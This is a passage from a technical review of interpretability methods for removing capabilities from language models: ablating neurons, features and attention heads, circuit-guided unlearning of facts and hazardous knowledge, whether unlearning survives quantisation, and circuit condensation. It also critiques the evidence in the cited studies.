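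The concept bottleneck's only inputs are how closely each biography matches 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The neuron and feature baselines ablate the units that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. They have an advantage because SHIFT never uses the labels from that data. SHIFT still matches the feature baseline on average and does better on the worst group.

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also show where accuracy changed. SHIFT raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors from the original classifier's 24.5% to 84.5%, but lowered it from 99.3% to 92.5% on the two groups from the training data. Some of the ablated features had therefore been helping on those latter groups, as expected if gender gave the answer there. Retraining brought the two figures to 91.1% and 95.1%, respectively.

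This is strong evidence that the classifier stopped relying on gender. It doesn't show that the language model lost its information about gender, since another classifier might still detect gender from the remaining activity. The ablated features also have legitimate uses, such as predicting "husband" in a biography. Loss on ordinary text would show how much removing them worsens the model's predictions, which accuracy on professions doesn't measure.

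### Was the comparison with neurons fair?

SHIFT depends on human judgement, so it works better with units that people can understand. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying it to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate survey, machine learning researchers rated how interpretable units were from 0 to 100. The most influential features in the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

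The neuron baseline is weaker evidence that features are better units to ablate, because it matches the number of units but not the strength of the removal. In the agreement test, hundreds of neurons were needed to match the effect of a few features, so ablating 55 of each was unlikely to be an equal comparison. A larger set of neurons might have removed more of the reliance on gender.

The "neurons" in this experiment were also single dimensions of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, like the two numbers in the toy example. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, argues that this choice made neurons look worse than they are. An MLP block first computes the activity of its hidden neurons, then multiplies those values by a matrix to produce its output. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages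 the model to align signals with individual hidden neurons. No such function acts on each output dimension, so the output dimensions lack this advantage.

Arora and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions. Features still had a small advantage over neurons when the units were chosen using integrated gradients, but not when they were chosen using relevance patching. The gap between features and neurons that Marks and colleagues found therefore came at least partly from their definition of a neuron and their scoring method. The two studies used very different models, so the size of each contribution is uncertain.

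### What a small set of neurons can remove

A circuit of about 200 hidden neurons was enough for near-perfect results on agreement when the researchers kept only those neurons. Ablating the circuit reduced the logit margin almost as much as ablating every neuron. The researchers ablated each neuron by replacing its activity with its average, so the result doesn't depend on setting neurons to zero.

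This removal was precise, but it was tested on only four sentence templates, with 40 test pairs for each. The circuits also treated the same neuron at different token positions as separate nodes, so an ablation could switch a neuron off at the subject noun and leave it on elsewhere. That isn't possible in ordinary text, where the subject can appear anywhere. Switching the neurons off at every position would remove more, and could damage other abilities that the agreement score doesn't measure.

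Single neurons sometimes have large effects too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct must work out that the state is Texas and then name Austin. Researchers found 257 influential neurons for this question and sorted 23 of them into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

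They then multiplied the activity of the most influential "say a capital" neuron by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. For most questions, at least one value changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore seems to help determine whether the model takes the final step from the state to its capital, but the model may still store the capitals when it doesn't take that step.

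Choosing neurons by their meaning remains difficult, even with automatic descriptions. The description of one of the top agreement neurons mentions the token "podem", a Portuguese verb form. When the researchers examined the neuron's activity, they found that it also responds to plural subjects in English. Someone using SHIFT who relied on the description could easily discard the neuron as irrelevant.

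### Removing one dimension of a head

Attention heads can also be divided into smaller parts. Each dimension of a head's output vector adds its own term to the residual stream, so researchers can zero the whole vector or just one dimension.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ablated both whole heads and single dimensions within them. The task was to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a short record in the prompt. They ranked heads by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the right answer, and kept those whose removal hurt performance on this task more than on control questions. After further checks, each of the five models had between one and nine heads left. They then ablated every dimension of these heads separately to find the most influential one.

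Most of their results concern detection rather than removal. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a head's activity when the model was retrieving network information. The table gives each classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On the original data, classifiers using whole heads scored 1.000 in every model. The new data combined internet records from another source with trivia questions.

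| Model | Heads | One dimension, original data | One dimension, new data | Whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

On the original data, a single dimension often looked as informative as the whole set of heads, but it mostly failed on new data. In Qwen3 8B, the single dimension was no better than a random one even on the original data. The signal is probably spread across several dimensions, as in the toy example, so a dimension that tracks the task on one kind of prompt may not track it on another.

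Detecting a capability is different from removing it, and even the whole heads seem unnecessary for this one. Kadir and colleagues replaced the selected heads' outputs at the final token with those from a prompt that had the same record but asked for the website's category. This lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.103 nats in Qwen3.5 4B, reducing its probability by about 10%. The drop was 0.020 nats in Qwen3.5 9B and zero to three decimal places in the other three models.

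The researchers suggest that the drops were small because the right answer's probability was already close to 1, leaving little room for change. But a probability near 1 can still fall a long way. The logit margin may have shrunk without changing the probability much, though the models could clearly still retrieve the answer.

Copying the heads' outputs in the opposite direction had a much larger effect, raising the log-probability of the network answer by 9.35 nats in Qwen3.5 4B even though the prompt asked for a category. The heads therefore carry information about the answer, but the model has other ways to get it. Since this experiment changed activity only at the final token, ablating the heads at every position might do more harm. Ablating one dimension of a head is unlikely to remove a capability that survives losing all of the head's information.

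### Ablating features during fine-tuning

Researchers can also ablate features during training, so that the model learns without them. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) reports that this has different results from ablation after training. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after training on the code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

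Setting four features to zero while the model wrote code left the rate at 88%. Ablating the identified features during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar concludes that the model can compensate for missing features when it runs, and that only further training can remove what it learned.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Enkhbayar selected features that were highly active when the model wrote insecure code, then used a statistical filter to remove likely false positives. Neither step tests whether a feature causes the behaviour. The feature that the paper highlights most also passed the filter but was not among the four set to zero. The ablation may have failed because it targeted the wrong features, not because other parts of the model compensated.

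The 76.7% figure also comes from Llama 3.2 3B, while the features come from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Those autoencoders don't apply to Llama, so the ablations were presumably on Gemma. The paper gives no separate starting rate for Gemma, so there is no way to tell how much the 88% differs from it.

The samples also seem small. All six rates in the main comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. The paper doesn't describe a run that ablated random features during fine-tuning, so the success may not depend on which features were ablated. It reports "modest degradation" on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but gives no score.

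A rate of 0% also doesn't prove the ability is gone, because a prompt warning the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to 0% without changing any weights or ablating any features. The rate is lower than the 16.7% for Llama before fine-tuning and the 10% after training on secure code alone, so the ablation may have done more than prevent the model from learning the new behavior.

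Ablation during training could still work differently. Suppose a model's prediction is w × f + u × g, where f is the activity of an unwanted feature, g is the activity of a useful one, and w and u are weights. The gradient for w is proportional to f. If f is held at zero throughout training, w doesn't change, so the model can't learn to rely more on the unwanted feature. It can reduce its error only by changing u.

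Ablating a feature during fine-tuning prevents new reliance on it but doesn't erase existing reliance. If the weight w on feature f was 2 before training, it is still 2 afterwards, and restoring f restores its effect. The retraining step in SHIFT avoids this problem by keeping the gender features ablated when the classifier runs. An experiment to distinguish prevention from removal would need to start with a model that already has the capability, ablate the same features during fine-tuning, and test the model with and without the ablation. Repeating the procedure with random features would show whether the choice of features mattered.

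## Retraining the located weights to make the removal last

Most of the ablations described so far act only while the model runs, whereas machine unlearning changes the weights. Most unlearning methods retrain the whole model, but some researchers use a circuit to decide which weights to retrain. For factual knowledge, this can make the removal hold across new question formats and make the facts harder to relearn. The benefit depends heavily on how they choose the weights, and the weights with the largest effect on the answer are often a poor choice.

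### From switching off to retraining

A researcher can write some ablations directly into the weights. Zeroing a head's rows of the output projection has the same effect as zeroing the head on every prompt, and adding a constant to the block's output turns this into mean ablation. Edges are harder to delete because every later component reads the same residual stream, and no weights belong to one edge alone.

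Zeroed weights can also recover if someone retrains the model. Suppose a block computes w(2) × w(1) × x. Setting w(2) to zero makes the block's output zero, but the gradient for w(2) is proportional to w(1) × x, so retraining can restore w(2) quickly if w(1) is intact. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and gradient descent can't restore the block, though other components may still relearn the task.

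The alternative is to train the located weights to stop producing the behaviour. With η for the size of a training step, each step changes a weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient of the loss

Here m is 1 for weights inside the chosen part of the model and 0 elsewhere. Retraining can preserve the other functions of a component that serves several tasks, while zeroing the component would destroy them. But retraining may also teach the model to withhold an answer that it still stores.

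### Looking up a fact and reading it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024, later published at ICML 2025) compared ways of choosing which weights to retrain in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. It used two datasets. One pairs 1,567 athletes with their sports (basketball, baseball or football), and the other, CounterFact, contains general facts, each with a false alternative answer.

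Their argument depends on a two-stage account of how models recall facts. When the model processes an athlete's name, early MLP blocks look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later heads and MLP blocks extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure each component's effect on the output tend to find the extraction stage. Retraining that stage may block one way of giving the answer while leaving the sport in the residual stream for other components to use.

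Guo and colleagues tested two output-based methods, attribution patching and causal tracing. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, and causal tracing measures how much restoring a component's activity brings back the right answer. To find the lookup stage for sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect an athlete's sport from the activity after each layer. In Gemma 7B, the probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers.

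CounterFact has too many different answers for this kind of probe, so Guo and colleagues instead used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the output. They then used it again to find the MLP blocks that feed those components, which in Gemma 2 9B were in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17. The lookup, output-based and random selections all contained the same number of parameters.

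The training loss has three terms:

loss = λ1 × forget loss + λ2 × loss on the other facts + λ3 × loss on ordinary text

When the aim is only to forget, the first term of the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is p, whereas plain gradient ascent has a gradient of size 1 − p. When p has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is therefore 0.01 rather than 0.99. The updates become small once the model has stopped giving the answer, which should reduce side effects. When the aim is to replace a fact, the first term rewards a chosen false answer instead.

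### Asking the same question in another format

The table gives exact scores from the first version of the paper. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the sport of every basketball player from Gemma 7B. In another, they replaced 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma 2 9B with false answers. The scores show how often each model still gave the original answer, except in the last column, which covers facts the model should keep.

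| Weights retrained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | CounterFact, paraphrase | CounterFact, multiple choice | CounterFact, kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 28.6% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 3.2% | 48.1% | 97.3% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 29.5% | 96.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 97.9% |
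| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 8.3% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 10.4% | 41.1% | 92.0% |

All six methods reduced accuracy on the original CounterFact prompts to zero, so results on those prompts don't show which method worked better. On multiple-choice questions, the model retrained with attribution patching still picked the original answer 94.4% of the time. Retraining the lookup blocks reduced this to 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

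The basketball scores are harder to interpret. The lookup model scored 11.0%, well below chance, so it was avoiding the right option. Every athlete in this forget set has the same answer, so the model could have learned to avoid "basketball" without losing the information about who plays it.

The side effects were small in most cases. When Guo and colleagues retrained a model to associate 16 athletes with golf, retraining the lookup blocks gave a score of 61.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Retraining all the MLP blocks or the whole model gave about 57%. Retraining the lookup blocks also preserved 97.0% of the other athletes' sports, compared with 89.0% for retraining the whole model.

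The later version of the paper used a harder test that assigned each athlete one of the other two sports at random, so no single new answer fit them all. Averaged over the three models, retraining the lookup blocks beat every other choice by more than 40% at giving the new answer to multiple-choice questions. When the target was a whole sport, most methods did about equally well.

### Relearning and leftover information

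To test relearning, Guo and colleagues took the athletes whose facts they had edited in the model and split them into two halves. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, to retrain the model on the true sports of one half, then tested it on the other. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery in the second half must come from knowledge that the edit left in the model.

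The model recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so if these figures are accuracies, 20% suggests that the model still tended to give its new false answers.

This advantage in relearning comes from a single task, editing small groups of athletes. Models relearned a whole sport too easily for the test to be useful, because a model retrained on "basketball" for half of the players can reasonably guess it for the rest. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered much, whichever weights Guo and colleagues had retrained.

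Guo and colleagues also trained new probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied the probes to the athletes whose sports they had edited. After output-based edits, the probes found the original sport in early layers almost every time. After lookup edits, they found it least often and increasingly found the new sport instead.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Retraining a late layer can't change the activity in earlier layers, so probes on those earlier layers will find the old answer whatever the edit does. For the sports task, Guo and colleagues had also chosen the lookup blocks by finding the layers where probes begin to succeed. The relearning and multiple-choice tests are more convincing because they measure what the model can still do.

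### Sorting components with a logic problem

Guo and colleagues had to identify the lookup stage by hand. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of components by searching for two circuits, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. Chen, Yang and colleagues decide each component's role using the AND, OR and ADDER gates that their team described in circuits. The paper calls these components neurons, but they are MLP blocks and the query, key and value parts of heads.

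The method has four steps:

1. Find a sufficient circuit for each set with a learned edge mask, and use noising and denoising to label the gates.
2. Give every unit a value of 1 if the model should keep it and 0 if the model should forget it. Treat each gate as a logical rule linking these values.
3. Add two requirements, that the forget circuit's output is 0 and the retain circuit's output is 1.
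4. Use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values meeting every rule at once, and keep the number of conflicts as low as possible.

Suppose the forget circuit works if either a or b is present, and the retain circuit needs both b and c. Breaking the forget circuit requires setting both a and b to 0, but the retain circuit needs b to stay at 1. The solver therefore marks a for forgetting and c for keeping, and reports a conflict over b. If the forget circuit instead needs both a and b, setting a to 0 breaks it, so b can stay.

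ADDER gates don't fit this scheme, because each input contributes only part of the output. Chen and colleagues treat them as OR gates in the forget circuit and AND gates in the retain circuit. This is the cautious choice, since it requires removing every contribution to the unwanted behaviour and keeping every contribution to the wanted one.

First, the forget units train for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the forget loss alone, which rewards a chosen replacement response. The conflict units then train for five epochs on the forget and retain losses together. All other units stay frozen.

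Chen and colleagues compared this with four other ways of choosing weights, based on gradients (DEPN and PCGU), weight attribution (WAGLE) and causal effects (MEMIT). They removed knowledge of cyberattacks from Zephyr 7B, using questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They repeated the experiment with four different retain tasks, and the table below shows the averages.

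| Weights retrained | Share of parameters | Hazardous questions right | Retain task right | Other tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.5% | 67.9% | 62.4% |
| Whole model, same forget loss | 100% | 31.9% | 49.7% | 37.0% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 32.3% | 52.2% | 37.9% |
| PCGU | 86.8% | 32.3% | 55.2% | 37.4% |
| DEPN | 78.8% | 29.4% | 60.9% | 40.6% |
| WAGLE | 90.0% | 29.6% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
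| CLUE | 58.2% | 27.6% | 79.8% | 42.9% |

CLUE has the best average in every column, and its clearest lead is on the retain task. Those scores partly reflect new learning, though, because training on the retain set improved the model's performance on that task. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 99.2%. The retain scores therefore don't measure how well the method preserves existing abilities.

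The last column is a better measure of side effects because it covers seven benchmarks not used in training. CLUE lowered that score from 62.4% to 42.9%, only about two points above WAGLE's. Random guessing would score roughly a third on these benchmarks, so the model lost most of its above-chance accuracy.

CLUE also selects much more than a small circuit. It retrains more than half of the parameters, and most of the selected units are in conflict. With three of the four retain tasks, only about 4–5% of units were purely for forgetting, and 43–44% were in conflict. Nearly all MLP blocks contained conflict units, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for different tasks share many of their MLP blocks.

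The division into two groups seems to help. When Chen and colleagues used one retain task and let the second stage retrain every unit instead of only the conflict units, accuracy on that task fell by 26 points. Skipping the first stage reduced forgetting by 4.5 points. But their ablation table doesn't include a random selection of units of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from retraining fewer weights. The main experiments also don't test relearning.

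In *CURE*, Chen, Amiri and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division to language models that recommend products or films. They sort heads and MLP blocks into forget-specific, retain-specific and shared groups, and update each group by its own rule so that the forget and retain losses conflict less. Compared with a baseline, they report an 18% improvement in unlearning, a 6% improvement in usefulness, and training that is 3.5 times as fast.

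### Which items are hard to remove

The same unlearning method can erase one item and barely affect another. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to predict this difference from circuits. They search for items that an unlearning run removes easily and items that it fails to remove, repeat the search five times, and keep only the items that appear each time. They then find one circuit for each group in the original model.

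For any other item, they find its circuit and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, s(E), and the hard circuit, s(H). The difficulty score is

difficulty = (1 − s(E)) / ((1 − s(E)) + (1 − s(H)))

The score ranges from 0, for a circuit identical to the easy one, to 1, for one identical to the hard one. An item with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard circuit scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

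Cheng and colleagues tested the difficulty score on TOFU, a dataset of invented author biographies. They measured forgetting as 100 minus a score for how closely the model's answers matched the original text. Averaged over four unlearning methods, forgetting was 57.8 on the standard forget set, 61.1 on a set with low difficulty scores and 43.7 on a set with high ones. Unlearning the high-difficulty set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge.

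Circuits for easy items favour short paths near the input, such as edges from the input to the first MLP blocks and between early blocks, and they often reuse a few edges. Circuits for hard items include more edges between later MLP blocks and from those blocks straight to the logits, and they spread their use over more edges. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a removal can disrupt a few shared early edges more easily than many scattered late ones. They haven't tested this by retraining or cutting the edges, so the difference in paths may correlate with difficulty without causing it.

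The score also depends on earlier unlearning runs, because the two reference circuits come from their results. A researcher can still compute it for new items without unlearning them. Scores based on two different unlearning losses had a correlation of 0.76, so the choice of loss matters somewhat. Longer inputs did not get higher scores, so a high score does not simply reflect a long input.

### Whether a removal survives compression

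Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller. In 2025, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that quantising a model after unlearning could restore the supposedly forgotten information.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, attribute this to the size of the changes. A common 4-bit format rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. If the nearest levels are 0.001 and 0.002, a change from 0.001200 to 0.001202 disappears because both values round to 0.001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that unlearning spread over the whole model can change each weight by only about 0.000002 before it harms other abilities too much.

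Retraining fewer weights allows larger changes to each. For a fixed amount of harm, the permitted change grows with the square root of the reduction, so retraining 1% of the weights allows changes ten times as large. Clearing the gap in this way would mean retraining fewer than 0.001% of the weights. A circuit is therefore not enough by itself, and their method, MANSU, adds a further step:

1. Use EAP-IG on 50 forget examples to rank the MLP blocks, and choose the top ten of the model's 32.
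2. Freeze the 1% of weights in these blocks that matter most to the retain set, and train the rest to forget.
3. After training, enlarge any change smaller than the gap until it equals the gap.

Sadhu and colleagues say the third step guarantees that every change survives, but their threshold doesn't ensure this. The threshold is the smallest gap between levels, and the levels are unevenly spaced, so a weight between two widely spaced levels could move by that much and still round to the same value. A tiny change can also survive if the weight was already close to a rounding boundary. The step should make survival much more likely, but the experiments are better evidence of that than the claimed guarantee.

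The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's biology questions. NPO, an unlearning method, trains the whole model to avoid the forget-set answers and uses a frozen copy of the original to limit how much the model changes.

| Method | Hazardous questions right | Change after 4-bit quantisation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, whole model | 26.0% | +5.0 points | 23.5% |
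| Gradient ascent, layers 14–16 | 54.7% | +2.7 points | 48.3% |
| NPO, whole model | 44.3% | −2.0 points | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | −4.0 points | 57.3% |
| MANSU without step 3 | 51.3% | −0.8 points | 47.1% |
| MANSU, random blocks | 50.0% | −2.4 points | 47.0% |
| MANSU, lowest-ranked blocks | 55.1% | +2.8 points | 45.1% |

The removal survived quantisation, and accuracy on the hazardous questions fell slightly further. The same was true in all eight combinations of two 8-billion-parameter models and four datasets. But NPO did nearly as well here without a circuit. The paper's claim that NPO forgets half as much contradicts its table, in which accuracy fell by 32.0 points with NPO and 33.3 with MANSU. Most of these scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests there were 300 questions, so the difference between −2.0 and −4.0 points after quantisation is about six answers.

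MANSU looks better in Qwen3 8B, though mainly because it does less damage. It lowered accuracy on the biology questions only from 80.3% to 61.7%, but MMLU fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 72.9%. NPO lowered the biology score to 28.3%, but MMLU fell to 49.2%, and quantisation restored 3.7 points of the hazardous knowledge.

The version with random blocks also survived quantisation, so surviving it doesn't depend on finding the right circuit. Using the circuit seems to improve the trade-off, with more forgetting and an MMLU score about ten points higher, but that comparison uses only one random selection. The result without step 3 is also puzzling, because enlarging changes after training would not normally raise MMLU from 47.1% to 57.3%.

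*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also aims to make unlearning survive quantisation, but chooses what to retrain more simply. It ranks whole layers by gradients, retrains those that matter much more for forgetting than for retaining, and freezes the rest. Surviving quantisation is a weaker test than relearning, since rounding weights gives the model no new information about the task. Sadhu and colleagues' main experiments don't include relearning, so MANSU may still leave knowledge that brief retraining would recover.

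### Does locating a circuit show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged the premise of this work by showing that causal tracing, which identifies the layers most important for recalling a fact, did not predict which layers were best to edit. A part of the model can have a large effect on a behaviour without being the best place to change it.

Guo and colleagues' results support that objection for output-based methods. On the basketball task, models still answered 77–85% of multiple-choice questions correctly after retraining the components chosen by attribution patching or causal tracing, about the same as after retraining random components (82%). Retraining the lookup blocks worked much better, which suggests that localisation can help if it identifies where the model retrieves the fact. The evidence covers only simple factual recall, for which researchers already had a detailed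 account of the mechanism.

MANSU complicates this explanation because EAP-IG is also output-based, yet the blocks it selected did better than random ones. Sadhu and colleagues present this result as a rebuttal of two earlier papers that doubted whether such circuits identify good targets for unlearning. One reason for the difference may be that MANSU selects only MLP blocks, so it can't choose the attention heads that extract an answer. Another may be that its hazardous-knowledge tests are all multiple choice, since attribution patching also looked successful in Guo and colleagues' experiments until they changed the question format.

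Sadhu and colleagues also cite a measure of how much EAP-IG's scores for the original circuit change after unlearning, which was 1.14 for MANSU and 0.74 for random blocks. However, retraining the circuit's own blocks is likely to change its scores more than retraining other blocks, whether or not the knowledge is gone. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that retrains the whole model, scored higher than MANSU at 1.43, but the model's MMLU score fell to 29.5%.

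CLUE's results also give localisation some support, but selecting more than half of the parameters does little to locate a capability. Hase and colleagues' warning still seems right as a default. A high score from causal tracing or attribution is not enough reason to expect that retraining a component will remove a fact in every format. A selection for retraining needs the same matched random controls as an ablation, and tests in more than one question format.

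### Retraining a circuit compared with ablating it

None of these studies retrains a circuit in one copy of a model, ablates the same circuit in another copy and compares the results. In their toxicity experiment, Li and colleagues compared ablating edges with retraining the whole model, so they changed both the method and the part of the model affected.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* contains the closest comparison. Besides retraining weights, Guo and colleagues trained masks that set individual weights to zero and left the others unchanged. On the basketball task, masks based on output tracing removed the answer on the original prompt by zeroing far fewer weights, but only masks on the lookup blocks also removed it in multiple-choice questions. Location therefore mattered in the same way for zeroing as for retraining.

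This doesn't show which of the two methods is better. The masks removed selected weights, not whole components, and training chose those weights using the forget and retain losses. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare relearning after masking and retraining at matched levels of removal. A direct test would apply both methods to the same MLP blocks and weaken the stronger removal until both left equal accuracy on the target. It would then measure performance on other question formats, general abilities, and recovery after identical retraining. A third copy of the model, with the blocks zeroed and the rest retrained on the retain set, would show whether repairing the damage after ablation also restores the capability.

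## Training a model so that a capability can be cut out

Most of the removals described so far start from a finished model that was not trained to keep its capabilities separate. Researchers can also change the model first, so that a later cut removes more of the target and less of everything else. Circuit Condensation retrains a finished model to perform one behaviour through fewer edges. Weight-sparse training produces a new model in which almost all the weights are zero. Gradient routing reserves some heads and neurons for one subject during training and deletes them afterwards. Of the three, only gradient routing was designed for removal, and it has by far the best evidence that removal works.

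### Concentrating a behaviour into fewer edges

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, freezes the model's weights and trains a LoRA adapter, a small addition to them. The graph treats all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, so GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges here. A closed edge carries its activity from a corrupted prompt (interchange ablation). Starting with every edge open, each round has four steps:

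1. Rank. Score the open edges with EAP-IG.
2. Prune. Close the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Heal. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's predictions.
4. Accept or restore. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 0.05 of its starting value, both through the remaining edges and with every edge open again. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on a mixed set of prompts must also rise by no more than 5%. If the cut fails, restore the last accepted state and try one half as large, down to 5% of the open edges.

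The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's predictions rather than the right answers. If it trained on the right answers, the adapter could learn the task afresh through the remaining edges, and the circuit would no longer describe the original model. The loop also works better because it cuts edges gradually. For circuits of at most 16 edges, it reached a median accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.026 for cutting straight to the same size and then healing for up to 2,000 steps.

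Senthil Kumar tested eight models with up to 4 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, induction, and completing the documentation of a Python function with the right argument name. The condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the frozen model in 30 of the 32 model–task combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The reduction was about 18-fold for IOI and induction, 5-fold for agreement and 3-fold for documentation. Running the same loop without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from searching it more carefully.

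### Cutting the condensed circuit

To check that the circuits carried the behaviour, Senthil Kumar closed all of a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model open. The control was to close an equal number of random edges. The table gives medians over models and runs. The last two columns show how many of a circuit's edges lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when closed alone.

| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Random edges cut | Chance | Edges that matter alone, condensed | Edges that matter alone, frozen |
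|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 15% | 0% |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 4% | 0% |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | about 0.05 | 12% | 0% |
| Documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 3% | 0% |

Cutting the circuit brings IOI almost exactly to chance, but the other three tasks end up well below it. The corrupted prompts probably explain the difference. In IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, so it favours neither of the original names. In the other tasks, the corrupted prompt has a different right answer, and the closed edges carry information that favours that answer.

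This is clearest for subject-verb agreement. After the cut, the model chooses the wrong verb 78% of the time, and that verb is the one that would be correct for the corrupted prompt. The intact model is right 74% of the time on the original prompt, so the cut model seems to do the task about as well as before, but using the corrupted prompt's noun. This is good evidence that the circuit carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the ability to make verbs agree.

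Permanently removing a capability would need a fixed replacement value, since ordinary text has no corrupted counterparts, and the circuits are sensitive to which value is used. When Senthil Kumar kept a documentation circuit and replaced everything else with average activity, accuracy was 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B with 512 edges but 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B with 64. Frozen circuits that closed a similar share of the graph were about as sensitive. These tests kept the circuit instead of cutting it, so the effect of cutting a condensed circuit with zeros or averages remains unknown.

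The last two columns of the table help in choosing between cutting a whole circuit and cutting one part of it. In a typical frozen circuit, no edge matters by itself, but in a typical condensed circuit with at most eight edges, every edge does. Of the edge pairs that interacted strongly, 87% had a joint effect smaller than the sum of their single effects, as in the earlier toy example where the output is a × b. Condensation therefore seems to replace redundant routes with chains that one cut can break. The measure may explain part of this pattern, because accuracy can't fall much further once one cut has destroyed it. If Senthil Kumar ran these tests with all the other edges closed, the results don't show how the full model would respond.

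Nothing in the training discourages the model from keeping other ways of doing the task outside the circuit. Healing makes the small circuit sufficient, and the accuracy check with every edge open doesn't test whether the rest of the model could do the task alone. The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, including all three name-movers, but leaves out three of the eight known backups. To make the circuit necessary as well, one would have to train the adapter to fail at the task when the circuit is cut.

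Senthil Kumar proposes condensation to make circuits small enough to verify, not to remove capabilities, and reports no test of other abilities after the cut. Even before any edges were cut, the adapter raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. It also lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 5 to 7 percentage points. The reorganisation was specific to the targeted task, though. After condensing IOI, an ordinary search found an IOI circuit 16 times smaller than in the original model, while the circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size.

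### Models with very few connections

Condensation has to target one behaviour at a time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models whose circuits are small in general, without choosing a behaviour beforehand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts with all its weights, and the number kept falls over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return, because each step computes gradients for every weight and a large enough update brings it back above the cutoff.

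In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

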